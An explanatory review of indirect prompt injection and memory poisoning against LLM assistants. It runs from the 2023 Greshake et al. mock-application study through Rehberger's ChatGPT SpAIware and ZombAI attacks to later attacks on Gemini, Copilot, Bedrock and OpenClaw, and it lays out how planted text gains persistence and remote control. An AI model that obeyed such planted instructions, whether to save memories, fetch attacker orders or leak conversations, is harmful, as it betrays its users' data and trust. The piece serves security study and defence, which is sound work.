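# Remote control and persistence of LLM assistants through indirect prompt injection

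## How a web page can take over an assistant, and what the 2023 paper showed

An AI assistant is a large language model that acts for a user through tools such as web browsing, email or file access. The model's context window is all the text it reads to produce a reply, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation, and anything the tools return. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an assistant will read while working for someone else. The planted text, or payload, may be in a web page, a document or an email.

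The attack is possible because the context window has no firm boundary between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where a properly written query guarantees that the engine never runs a user's text as a command. A language model offers no such guarantee because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Delimiters, role labels and written warnings help, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) they do not create a hard security boundary.

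Since 2022, users have attacked chatbots by typing prompts meant to override the developer's rules. In indirect injection, the user is the victim instead. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) that one page containing malicious instructions can compromise everyone whose assistant retrieves it. The tools available to the assistant limit how much damage the attack can do.

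Long-term memory makes the damage last beyond one session. A session is one conversation or task, after which the software clears the context window. Long-term memory consists of notes that an assistant saves in one session and reads in later ones. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes this saving and reading with two equations. In the first, M′ = M ∪ W(U, M), the new memory M′ is the old memory M plus whatever the writing mechanism W saves from the input U, which includes any document the user attaches. In the second, y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)), the model G bases a later reply y on a new input U′ and on the notes that the retrieval mechanism R selects. An attacker who controls a document in U can therefore influence y long after the document has left the context window. This attack is called memory poisoning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) notes that agents retrieve stored entries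 without verifying their origin.

Stored material comes back in two ways. ChatGPT's "memories" and Gemini's "saved information" are loaded into every later conversation, whatever the user asks. A poisoned email or calendar invitation has no effect until a search retrieves it. Always-loaded memory guarantees that the text will be in the context window, but the model may still not follow it. This is a weaker guarantee than the one Brodt and colleagues describe, which is that the text will be reactivated.

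### The mock application

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* and tested it on several systems. They posted a first version in February 2023 and presented the final one at a workshop on AI and security that November, and the experiments changed a good deal in between. In February the team had no access to Bing Chat, Microsoft's new search chatbot, or to a programming interface for ChatGPT, so they tested an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, with simulated assistant tools. Sahar Abdelnabi recalled in CyberWire's *A dark side to LLMs* (2023) that they did all the experiments and writing in one week.

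The older model often lost track of the attacker's goal, and the team had trouble getting it to keep fetching instructions over several exchanges. They expected better models to fix this. By April, with GPT-4 available, Abdelnabi told CyberWire that the attacks worked much better on the newer model. This was an impression from repeated trials, without counts, but it went against the hope that more capable models would recognize planted text.

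In the final paper, the demonstrations of remote control, persistence and two-stage injection all ran on a mock application that the team built on GPT-4. Its system prompt described an assistant inside the user's browser and listed its tools: web search, a view of the current page, a fetch command for web addresses, email, and a small key-value memory, where the assistant could save a note under a name and read it back. To use a tool, the model wrote the tool's name and an input, and the researchers supplied the result from text they had prepared. The fetch command therefore never contacted an attacker's server. The system prompt also included an instruction to avoid prompt injections, which made no visible difference in the published runs.

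### Remote control and persistence

In remote control, which security writers call command and control, a compromised assistant repeatedly fetches new instructions from a place the attacker can edit. In the paper's transcript, the payload is written as a notice about an update feature and tells the assistant to check an address for updated instructions before it handles each request. When the user asks for a summary of the current website, GPT-4 first issues the fetch command and receives a one-line order to respond in a pirate accent. It then views the website, a short text about birds, and gives a fair summary (birds fly and sing, some carry diseases, some use tools) in the voice of a pirate.

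The accent makes the takeover easy to see, and a real attacker would presumably choose an order that didn't change the summary's tone. The source of the order matters because the original payload contains no harmful request, and whoever controls the address could change the order from one request to the next. The update pretext also remains relevant. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple overrides, and a bogus update notice is a form of social engineering.

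The transcript is limited because it contains only one user request after the takeover, and therefore only one fetch. The payload required a check before every request, but the published run ends before a second check, and the command at the address never changes.

An attack is persistent if the attacker's influence outlasts the session in which it began. The researchers demonstrated this using the mock application's memory. In the first session, the compromised assistant saved a note named "last conversation", which contained the instruction to use a pirate accent, followed by a true statement that the conversation was about birds. The researchers then deleted the session and started a fresh instance, which behaved as the assistant had before the attack. When the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, it retrieved the note and answered in a pirate accent again.

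The reset cleared the first context window, so the injected instruction reached the new instance only through the memory store. The new instance retrieved it as text and had no reliable way to tell it from a legitimate note.

This store has features of both kinds of stored material. The note sits in the assistant's own memory, as a ChatGPT memory does, but it stays dormant until someone asks for it, as a poisoned email does. A user who never asked about the last conversation would not have encountered the attack again. The printed transcript goes straight from the reset to that question, so the only evidence of normal behaviour in between is the paper's description.

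### The two-stage injection

A long payload on a public page is more likely to be noticed than a short one, so the two-stage attack splits the text. The researchers hid a short instruction from ordinary visitors in the middle of their own copy of Wikipedia's article on Albert Einstein. When a user asks the mock search assistant where Einstein was born, it retrieves the altered article and follows the instruction to search for a particular keyword. That search returns the second payload. The assistant then gives the correct birthplace (Ulm, in the Kingdom of Württemberg) in a pirate accent.

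In the test, the second payload was again a single line. According to the paper, it could have been any length and as blatant as the attacker liked, because the user would not normally see it. The paper also uses the February version of the experiment, where the injected text made up only 1.8% of the context window, as evidence that a few planted words can affect the model despite all the other text it is reading.

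This run shows the takeover itself, because it begins with an uncompromised assistant and an innocent question. So does a related demonstration, in which the user asks the mock assistant to check for new email and the assistant forwards a planted message to every contact in the address book. The remote-control and persistence runs don't show the takeover, because they begin with a model that the researchers had already compromised.

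### The tests on Bing Chat

Once the team had access to Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, they could test planted text on a real product. They wrote web pages as local files, opened them in Microsoft's Edge browser, and talked to Bing Chat in the browser's sidebar, which could read the current page if the user allowed it. The user only had to chat while the page was open, even if they never asked about it.

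The tests also showed harms other than remote control and stored instructions. In one, the chatbot tried to learn the user's real name and put it in a link that would have sent it to the attacker when clicked, a form of exfiltration. In another, it told the user they had won a gift voucher and offered a link to a fake login page. Planted text also led it to give wrong summaries, promote one brand of camera, and deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Some pages only degraded the service, for instance by giving the model long background tasks until it timed out. These attacks were less consistent, and instructions not to use the search tool worked often but not always.

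In one test, the researchers planted text instructing Bing Chat to keep *The New York Times* out of its answers and to call the newspaper untrustworthy if asked. The chatbot went beyond these instructions by running its own searches to support that position. In one session it cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge as evidence of lost credibility, though the article was not about that. The researchers concluded that an injection can influence later tool calls, whose results then reinforce the injection.

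The injection often lasted through the conversation. In Vice's March 2023 article *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, Kai Greshake said that it stayed active until the user had cleared the conversation and closed the poisoned page. The paper suggests that the injection also lasts because the model's earlier answers remain in the context window and may influence later ones. In these tests, Bing Chat carried nothing into a new conversation. Microsoft told Vice that it was taking action and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge.

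The paper tested one other real product, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Text in one open file could alter the code that Copilot suggested in another. The February version reported that this was much less effective in larger projects.

### How much the transcripts prove

The mock runs show that GPT-4 would carry out each step when given the right text. Starting from an already compromised model was a reasonable shortcut, since the two-stage run and the Bing Chat tests both show that a page can compromise one. But the team published no run of the whole chain, from a poisoned page through a saved note to a second session, and each step could fail in ways that testing it alone would not reveal.

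A more serious weakness is that the researchers passed tool results, including web pages, fetched orders and saved notes, to the model as system messages. GPT-4's chat format labels every message with a role, and the "system" label normally marks the developer's own instructions, so the attacker's text arrived with the highest authority the format could give it. A product that labelled the same text as tool output would have given the model a cue, missing from these runs, that the text did not come from the developer.

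Correct source labels would probably have made the 2023 attacks harder without ruling them out. The Bing Chat tests support this, because Microsoft's software, not the researchers, decided how the page entered the context window. OpenAI was more hopeful that year. Its documentation for the new chat format, quoted by Vice, said that labelling the source of each piece of text gave an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections. Later research gives less reason for optimism. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, even when its label contradicts this. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the model's first layer, which turns a given token into the same vector of numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document. Giving document tokens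 a distinct vector reduced average attack success on one text benchmark from 14.7% to 4.9%. OpenAI also reports that models trained to rank instructions by trust level are better at resisting injections in tool outputs.

The transcripts also don't show how often the attacks work, and the paper gives no success rates. The team set the sampling temperature to 0, at which a model picks its most probable next token every time, so the model would nearly always give the same answer to the same input. The runs don't show what would happen if the user asked a different question, the page were longer or the payload were worded differently. Researchers have since measured success rates, including for planted memories.

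The 2023 paper leaves a proper measurement of these attacks to future work and explains why. A chat session changes with every reply, so a measurement would have to cover how often users' requests trigger the planted text, how consistent the manipulation remains over follow-up questions, and how results vary over many generations and topics. The paper instead reports that its payloads often worked on the first attempt, and it keeps the spelling mistakes of the first drafts to show how little skill was needed.

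The team used a mock application for practical and ethical reasons. They could not get access to ChatGPT's plugins or to Microsoft 365 Copilot. A two-stage attack on Bing Chat would have required planting text on a public page that the search engine had indexed, where other people's assistants could have read it, so the team decided not to place injections in any public source. They reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft, and released the mock application with its prompts so that others could repeat the runs. That restraint is a good reason for the gap in the evidence, but nobody in this study remotely controlled a commercial assistant or planted a lasting memory in one.

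Brodt and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. They sorted 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 by the attack stages each one reached, and found neither persistence nor remote control in any entry from 2023, including Greshake's. They list plugins among the targets of Greshake's work, although that paper reports no test on ChatGPT's plugins. They also argue that remote control depends on persistence, since an attacker without a lasting foothold cannot keep sending orders. The 2023 transcripts do not show the two together. The assistant that fetched orders had nothing saved in memory, and the note saved in memory contained a fixed order about an accent. The February version did mention that a stored payload could fetch further instructions, but Greshake's team did not test that combination. Brodt and colleagues date the combination's first appearance in a real product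 to October 2024, when instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory made it return repeatedly to a public page for new commands.

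## ChatGPT's memory in 2024: stored spying instructions and remote control

Johann Rehberger, who documents security flaws in AI products on his blog, Embrace The Red, built up to the October 2024 attack over several months. He first got ChatGPT to save false facts about the user, then instructions that leaked the user's conversations, and finally instructions to fetch new commands from a website.

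These attacks relied on ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI began testing with a small share of users in February 2024, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), and which both free and paying users had by September. Willison (2024) called the design "delightfully simple". The system prompt gave the model a tool for saving notes, which were loaded into later conversations. The model could save details when users asked it to, but also without being asked. Since the same model read documents and web pages, anyone who wrote one could try to trigger the tool.

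### False memories

Rehberger tried this in May 2024. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* describes three ways to plant memories. In one, a user referred to a Google Doc containing planted instructions, and ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory, then used them in a new conversation. In another, the memories came from an uploaded image. Rehberger could create dozens of false memories at once and delete all the real ones with a simple injection.

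Attacks through web pages were harder. ChatGPT fetched his test page but at first refused to call the memory tool. He suspected a strict rule that blocked tools once outside text had entered the conversation. Further tests ruled this out, because other arrangements of the instructions worked a few times, though not reliably. He concluded that the resistance probably came from the model and not from a control in the surrounding software. The May tests therefore provided good evidence that the attack worked through documents and images, but only weak evidence that it worked through web pages.

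OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because false memories corrupt data in the user's profile and affect every later conversation. The classification makes some sense if the fault is that the model follows malicious text, since training can reduce that. But the software also let the model save permanent memories without asking the user. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) criticizes OpenAI for not requiring the user's approval for each new memory, and gives the example of a planted memory that makes ChatGPT refuse all further requests. The memories Rehberger planted next were also instructions.

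### SpAIware

Rehberger's second attack, which he named SpAIware, combined memory with an older method of leaking data through image links. When a chatbot's reply includes an image link, the app requests the image from the server named in the link. The link can contain extra text, which the server's owner can read in the request log. An injection can therefore make the model add part of the conversation to an image link, and the app sends that text to the server when it tries to display the image.

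Rehberger had reported this leak to OpenAI in April 2023. That December, OpenAI added a link check called url_safe, in which the app checks with OpenAI's servers that an image's address is safe before loading it. Willison (2023) found the fix "a bit weird", since OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside sites. The check also protected users only if their app performed it. The web version did, but the iPhone app did not, and OpenAI released its macOS and Android apps without it in 2024.

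Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* shows the whole attack on the macOS app:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to open an untrusted web page or document.
2. Instructions in that material make ChatGPT save a memory, which contains a standing order to leak the conversation.
3. ChatGPT loads the memory into every new conversation.
4. As the user chats, ChatGPT adds the user's messages and its own answers to the address of a remote image. The app requests the image without checking the address, and the text reaches the attacker's server.

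The image was invisible, so the conversation looked normal. The user's best chance of noticing was the "Memory updated" message that ChatGPT displayed when it saved a note. Once ChatGPT had saved the note, the attacker no longer needed the original page.

Rehberger reported the full chain in June 2024. In July his planted text stopped working and he had to find a replacement, so an attacker would also have had to keep up with OpenAI's changes. In September, OpenAI fixed the leak in version 1.2024.247 of the app, and Rehberger presented the attack at a security conference on September 20.

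The fix stopped the app from sending conversations out through images, but a web page or document could still write memories, which was the problem Rehberger had reported in May. He advised users to check their saved memories for suspicious entries and noted that temporary chats did not use memory. He also said that the same method could, in principle, let an attacker keep updating the instructions.

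### The "ZombAI" demonstration

By early October 2024 Rehberger had a working version of that idea and reported it to OpenAI. He presented it at the Black Hat Europe conference that year and wrote it up in 2025 in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*. He called a hijacked ChatGPT a "ZombAI", after the "zombie" computers in a botnet, a network of machines that one attacker controls.

As before, the attack began when a user opened a poisoned page in ChatGPT, which planted a memory. This time the memory was an instruction to open a page on a public website and carry out the command found there, rather than a fixed spying task. Rehberger had planned one check a day, but for the demonstration he made ChatGPT check whenever the user started a conversation or typed a greeting.

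ChatGPT cached the pages it read, so a second visit to the same address would have returned the old command. Rehberger solved this by storing a counter in ChatGPT's memory alongside the instruction to check for commands. At each check, ChatGPT raised the counter by one, saved the new value and opened the page with that number. To issue another command, Rehberger published it on the next page in the sequence.

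The first command changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory, and others added more false facts, so that the memory described the user as a 102-year-old named Neo who lived in the Matrix. Another command made ChatGPT generate a picture based on these memories, and the picture reflected those details. The content was a joke, but it showed that a remote command could rewrite memory and operate a second tool. The picture also depended on what earlier commands had stored, so an attacker could build up an effect over several conversations.

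Rehberger also made ChatGPT send data to a server whose logs he could read. The September fix had blocked the easy way to do this, and he had to bypass the link check both to leak data and to fetch commands. The security company Tenable (2025) found a similar bypass before learning of his work and reported it to OpenAI in December 2024.

Rehberger made three recommendations to OpenAI:

- ask the user for confirmation before saving a memory;
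- revisit the link check to deal with the bypasses;
- disable automatic tool use once untrusted material has entered the conversation.

Requiring confirmation would have disrupted both the initial takeover and the later remote control, because ChatGPT had to save the counter each time it collected a command. The user would have seen a puzzling request at the start of every conversation. Disabling automatic tools would have been the strongest measure, since it would have stopped the poisoned page from reaching memory. It would also have been the least convenient, because people often want an assistant to read something and then act on it.

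### What had changed since the 2023 mock-up

Greshake's team had shown remote control and persistence only separately. Rehberger combined them in ChatGPT, a commercial product that fetched live pages. The planted instruction also took effect without the user having to ask about an old conversation, and the commands changed from one check to the next.

Rehberger demonstrated the attack only on his own account. He published screenshots and videos but no success rates, and he reported no attack on a real user. He had controlled individual ChatGPT instances and described the result only as the "foundational elements" of a botnet. The hijacked assistant could do only what ChatGPT's tools allowed, and only when the user opened a conversation.

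Other researchers soon confirmed that text on web pages could still add memories to ChatGPT. *Tenable's OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes an attack the company reported in December 2024. By then ChatGPT passed web pages to a separate model that could not see the user's memories, presumably to contain injections. Tenable got instructions past this barrier and could plant new memories and extract existing ones. It notes that an attacker would not need to own a website, because they could put the instructions in a comment under a popular article. The advisory lists no fix, and its timeline ends in March 2025 with a series of requests for an update.

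### How OpenAI has changed ChatGPT since

OpenAI has done most to strengthen the link check. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* dates a major improvement to around August 2025 and reports that it stopped the attacks from the Black Hat talk. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the current check, which uses a separate crawler, with no access to conversations, to record addresses that exist on the public web. ChatGPT may open an address automatically if it exactly matches a recorded one, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain a user's private data. Otherwise, ChatGPT must try a different site or the user must agree to open the link after seeing a warning.

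Rehberger considers this a significant improvement, though he says small amounts of information can still leak. He also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of a new product, much as the macOS app shipped without it. The check is meant to limit the information that can leave a conversation in a web address, not to stop remote control. OpenAI states that it does not make a page's content trustworthy, and that content includes any instructions from an attacker.

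OpenAI also restricted memory, but researchers found gaps. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes two limits in place by late 2025. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat after using connectors, which link it to services such as Gmail. It also would not open an attacker's web address stored in memory, as the ZombAI had done to get its orders. But a file the user shared could still make ChatGPT save memories. Radware used one to plant a rule that made ChatGPT read and follow an email from the attacker every time the user sent a message. The attacker could presumably change the orders by sending another email, giving them remote control through the victim's inbox. Radware reported the flaws in September 2025 and OpenAI fixed them that December, but Radware does not explain what the fix changed.

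OpenAI also changed how ChatGPT forms memories. The 2024 system wrote them only during a conversation, usually in response to a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and in June 2026 it announced a much-expanded version in *Dreaming*. Planted text that influences a chat might now reach memory without a visible call to the memory tool. But the process also rewrites and updates what it stores, so an exact instruction like the ZombAI's might not survive. In the announcement, OpenAI judges memory by whether it carries context forward, respects preferences and stays current, and does not list resistance to planted text among these aims.

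The sources of ChatGPT's memory have also widened. By late October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* listed past chats, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, where strangers can send text. The page explains how to review and remove memories after they are saved, but it doesn't describe the kind of approval step Rehberger wanted or mention prompt injection.

ChatGPT may now show which chat, file or email contributed to a personalized answer, which could help a user trace a planted memory to its origin. However, OpenAI warns that these sources may be incomplete, and the new memory summary makes review harder because it leaves out some of what ChatGPT can use. Some users can switch back to the older list of individual memories. To remove something completely, a user must delete both the memory and the chat, file or email it came from.

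Users can also keep some conversations separate. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since August 2026 users can switch an existing project to project-only memory, which stops information from passing between that project and other chats. Temporary chats still create no memories, but since August they can use existing ones, only if the user chooses this at the start. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a setting closer to Rehberger's third recommendation. OpenAI's *Memories* says this setting prevents memories from being generated from any session that involves web searches or certain outside tools.

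The 2024 ZombAI had to wait for a new conversation or a greeting before it could check for an attacker's orders. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", ChatGPT agents that keep working between conversations. Such an agent could in principle check for orders while its user was away.

ChatGPT's strictest protection, Lockdown Mode, is optional. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organizations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. It restricts browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode and most images in replies. These restrictions would have blocked SpAIware's leak and made it much harder to send a ZombAI new commands. But OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page states that the setting "does not change memory", and that instructions in an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's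 behaviour.

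## Attacks on other assistants and agents in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had also given their assistants long-term memory, and researchers had planted text in all three companies' products. Two other attacks needed no memory feature. One controlled Microsoft's Copilot within a single session, and the other used a file that an agent reads on a schedule.

### Google Gemini: a memory write that waited for the user

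When Rehberger tested Gemini's memory in late 2024, Gemini generally did not use sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while processing untrusted material. He had not found this protection in ChatGPT. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how he bypassed it in Gemini in a demonstration published in February 2025.

The user uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document made Gemini include in the summary an order to save certain details about the user if the user gave a common reply such as "yes" or "no". The summary ended by offering to say more about Einstein. When the user accepted, Gemini treated the memory write as the user's request. It saved that the user was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat, and these details remained available in later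 sessions.

The protection failed because it applied only while Gemini was reading the document, and the planted instruction stayed in the context window afterwards. Such a protection has to remain active for as long as the untrusted text is in the context. Rehberger recommended requiring the user's confirmation for sensitive tools once untrusted text has entered the context, and he had made a similar recommendation to OpenAI.

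The attack had practical weaknesses. The user had to continue the conversation, the conditional instruction was visible in the summary, and Gemini showed a notice when it saved a memory. The saved text contained only false facts, so Gemini fetched no new instructions.

Rehberger reported the problem in December 2024. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low, though the product team left open the possibility of a fix. The low impact rating is harder to defend than the low likelihood rating, given how long a false memory can last. According to Techzine, Google had responded to earlier attacks of this type by restricting the links that Gemini could display, which blocked the known method of leaking data but did not address the delayed trigger.

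The same trigger worked the next autumn on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of Copilot that companies use with their email and documents. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a repeat of the SpAIware attack, in which a user uploads another document about Einstein and answers a harmless question at the end of the summary. Copilot then saves a standing instruction to put any password or code the user mentions into a small web page. When Copilot displays that page in a later conversation, the page requests a file from Rehberger's server and includes the secret in the file's address.

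Microsoft had turned the memory feature on by default. Its April 2026 documentation said that memory changes created no audit log entries, so a company's security team would have struggled to find a poisoned memory. Microsoft reported the memory write as fixed in December 2025 and the leak as fixed in March 2026. Rehberger thinks the memory fix probably consists of more model training and content blocking.

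### Amazon Bedrock: instructions in a session summary

Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot saved planted text by calling a memory tool. Agents built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for companies that develop their own AI applications, can form memories without calling a tool. At the end of each session, a model summarizes the conversation, and Bedrock adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

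*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on this process. The team built a travel chatbot that could book trips and read websites. In their scenario, an attacker persuades a user to give the chatbot a link to a national parks guide that contains text hidden from human visitors.

The hidden text targeted the model that would later write the summary, not the one answering the user. Bedrock's summarization prompt included everything the chatbot's tools had returned, including the page. The planted text imitated the formatting that marked the start and end of the conversation, so the summarizing model read part of the page as instructions about how to summarize. Meanwhile, the chatbot gave a normal answer about the parks.

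In the demonstration, the user came back several days later to book a flight. The chatbot booked it correctly, but it also followed the instructions in its memory and sent the booking details to the attacker by opening a web address that contained them. To trigger the leak, the user only had to start a new session and ask for something.

Unit 42 calls the destination a command-and-control server, but in the demonstration the chatbot only sent data to it and received no commands. The chatbot made the request with a web-reading tool, so an attacker could perhaps have put new instructions in the reply, but Unit 42 did not report testing this. The attack was therefore persistent but not remote control in the sense used here.

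Amazon responded that developers can easily reduce the risk by turning on Bedrock's protections, especially a filter for prompt attacks, which the researchers had left off. The researchers agreed that the protections could stop their specific attack and said the attack did not reveal a vulnerability in Bedrock itself, but they published no test with the filter on. The case therefore shows what can happen to a minimally protected agent, but gives no estimate of how many real Bedrock agents are exposed.

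ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarizes a later attack by the security company Zenity on Bedrock AgentCore, a related Amazon service. Zenity's researchers used prompt injection to make one publicly accessible agent reveal its temporary login credentials. The credentials' default permissions let them read and change other agents in the same account and region, including their long-term memories, without any further injection.

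### Reprompt: new orders within one Copilot session

*Reprompt* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, that did not use long-term memory. The attack began with a link to Copilot's real web address that contained a prompt. Many assistants support such links so that a website can open the assistant with a question already filled in. Copilot ran the prompt as soon as the user clicked the link.

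Copilot received the first prompt as the user's own message, so that prompt was not strictly an indirect injection. It told Copilot to open an address on the attacker's server and follow the instructions there, which were indirect injections. Each reply from the server requested another piece of information and gave the address to send it to. In the published example, the server requested in turn the user's local time, location, other personal details and a summary of the user's last conversation.

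Copilot's safeguard for removing sensitive data from web addresses covered only the initial request. The exchange continued even if the user closed the Copilot tab, because the login session remained valid. The instructions existed only in that session's context window, and each reply from the server triggered the next step. Varonis points out that a server could base each question on earlier answers, although its printed example follows a fixed sequence.

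Windows Central (2026) reports that Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in August 2025 and that Microsoft had patched it by January 13, 2026. Reprompt did not affect the business version of Copilot, but in June 2026 Varonis announced SearchLeak, a similar attack on that version's search function.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) also describes a persistent attack on Copilot Personal. When a user asks Copilot to summarize a web page, hidden text in the page makes Copilot save the attacker's instructions to memory. Unlike Rehberger's Gemini attack, this one did not have to wait for another reply. In one test, the planted memory made Copilot say that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. Changing a password or logging out did not remove the memory, but users could delete it in Copilot's settings, so Varonis' description of the injection as "persisting forever" is too strong.

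The instructions in that memory did not tell Copilot to return to a server for new ones. CoSnitch also included a one-click data leak like Reprompt's, but Varonis demonstrated the memory write separately. Varonis reported the flaws to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on August 18, 2026. Varonis had seen no evidence that anyone had used the attack on real victims.

### OpenClaw: orders that the agent checks on a schedule

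OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, released it in late 2025, and it quickly became popular. It can manage calendars, browse the web, send messages through apps such as WhatsApp, and run system commands. By default, it also runs every 30 minutes without being prompted and carries out the tasks listed in a file called HEARTBEAT.md.

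McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) at the security company HiddenLayer used OpenClaw's heartbeat file to control the agent in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*. The attack began when a user asked OpenClaw to summarize a web page. Text in the page led the agent to download and run a script without asking the user for approval. The script added instructions to the heartbeat file that made the agent visit the researchers' server every half hour, look for new tasks and carry them out. One task made it send the researchers the user's stored access keys, which OpenClaw kept in an unencrypted file.

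The user only had to ask for the summary. Unlike Rehberger's ZombAI, OpenClaw would then check for orders even while its user was asleep. The file also gave the attacker's text unusual authority, because OpenClaw copies the file's contents into the system prompt of each new chat, alongside the developer's instructions.

Once the agent had run the script, the attacker could run any command on the computer without going through the language model. McCauley and colleagues acknowledge this and say they went through the model anyway to demonstrate other weaknesses. The script may not have been necessary even for the attack through the model, since OpenClaw can edit its own workspace files. In a separate test, planted text alone made the agent change its saved memories, after which it wrote in capital letters in every chat.

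HiddenLayer reports no response from OpenClaw to this finding. OpenClaw warned users during setup that it was insecure. It also offered a way to isolate the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, but users had to turn it on. Its developers had quickly fixed an unrelated flaw that let a malicious web page run commands.

The researchers also worried about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had more than 1.5 million registered accounts at the time. A successful injection in a popular post could reach many agents at once, which would bring Rehberger's idea of a botnet closer to reality. They did not test this. The number of real agents is also uncertain because Moltbook could not verify who was behind an account.

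### Planted memories in real use

All of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. The best evidence of real use comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found that 31 ordinary businesses, in more than a dozen industries, had used 50 distinct prompts to try to plant promotional memories in people's assistants.

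The prompts were usually behind a "Summarize with AI" button, which opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in, as in Reprompt. The prompt contained instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts included instructions to save whole passages of advertising copy. If the assistant complied, it would store the recommendation in long-term memory and might favour the company when the user later asked about a related subject. None of the prompts Microsoft describes contained instructions to fetch further orders.

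Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that website owners can install, which their makers advertise as a way to make a site more visible in AI answers. Several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a security company. The businesses behind the prompts were real, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them.

These figures count attempts, not successful changes to memory. Microsoft says that the results varied between assistants and over time, and its account of an executive who spends millions on a planted recommendation is hypothetical. Varonis notes in its CoSnitch article that clicking such a link normally only fills in Copilot's input box, and that the user must still press Enter. A careful user could read the instruction before sending it. Microsoft says that it has added protections to Copilot, including filters for known injection patterns,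 and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours.

There is less evidence of criminal use. HiddenLayer describes several malicious "skills" (add-on instructions for OpenClaw) published in a public collection. They contained instructions for the agent to install a program that steals passwords from Apple computers. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect injection. Neither report establishes that a criminal has kept someone's assistant under remote control through prompts.

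### Does remote control need persistence?

The survey by Brodt and colleagues offers a way to compare these attacks. It divides them into seven stages:

1. planted text enters the context window;
2. the text overcomes the model's restrictions;
3. the compromised assistant explores what it can reach;
4. the attack becomes persistent;
5. the attacker gains remote control;
6. the attack spreads to other users or systems;
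7. the attacker achieves a goal, such as stealing data.

Attackers can skip stages, and none of the 36 incidents and studies in the survey covered more than five.

Only two of the attacks, ZombAI and Reprompt, achieved remote control through prompts alone. Some others used an injection to run ordinary malware. In one, Rehberger put instructions on a web page that made Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic agent that operates a computer, run a malicious program. The program then received commands directly from the attacker. He did much the same with Devin, a coding agent.

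An attacker who works through prompts can do only what the assistant's tools permit, and only while the model keeps following the orders. Ordinary malware has neither limit, but conventional security software is more likely to recognize it. The attack on OpenClaw that HiddenLayer described just after the survey's period ended combined the two methods. A script installed the instructions, and the language model then collected and followed the new orders.

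The count of two also depends on how strictly one defines remote control. The survey classifies Radware's attack on ChatGPT as persistent but not as remote control, although the attacker could presumably have changed the instructions by email.

The survey credits the 2023 paper with neither persistence nor remote control, which is harder to justify. This is possibly because Greshake's team showed them only on a mock application, while the survey is meant to cover attacks on products in real use. But the survey's table also includes entries whose targets it describes only as a "GenAI-powered app" or a multi-agent system, so its intended scope does not clearly explain the omission.

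Whether remote control requires persistence, as Brodt and colleagues claim, depends on how persistence is defined. They describe it both as survival beyond a single inference (one run of the model) and as a foothold across sessions. Reprompt meets only the first description, because it repeatedly collected new orders but saved nothing for a later session. The survey's table lists its persistence as "Session". The 2023 remote-control transcript also involved no saved memory, but it includes only one fetch, so it is weaker evidence that remote control can work without persistence across sessions.

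Reprompt is a counterexample to the claim that remote control requires persistence, which here means surviving after the session ends. The claim would be true but trivial if persistence meant only surviving from one run of the model to the next, since nobody can send a series of orders in a single run. An attacker needs the instruction to fetch orders to stay in the context window, and an ongoing session can keep it there. Saving the instruction in memory or in a file lets the control continue into later sessions.

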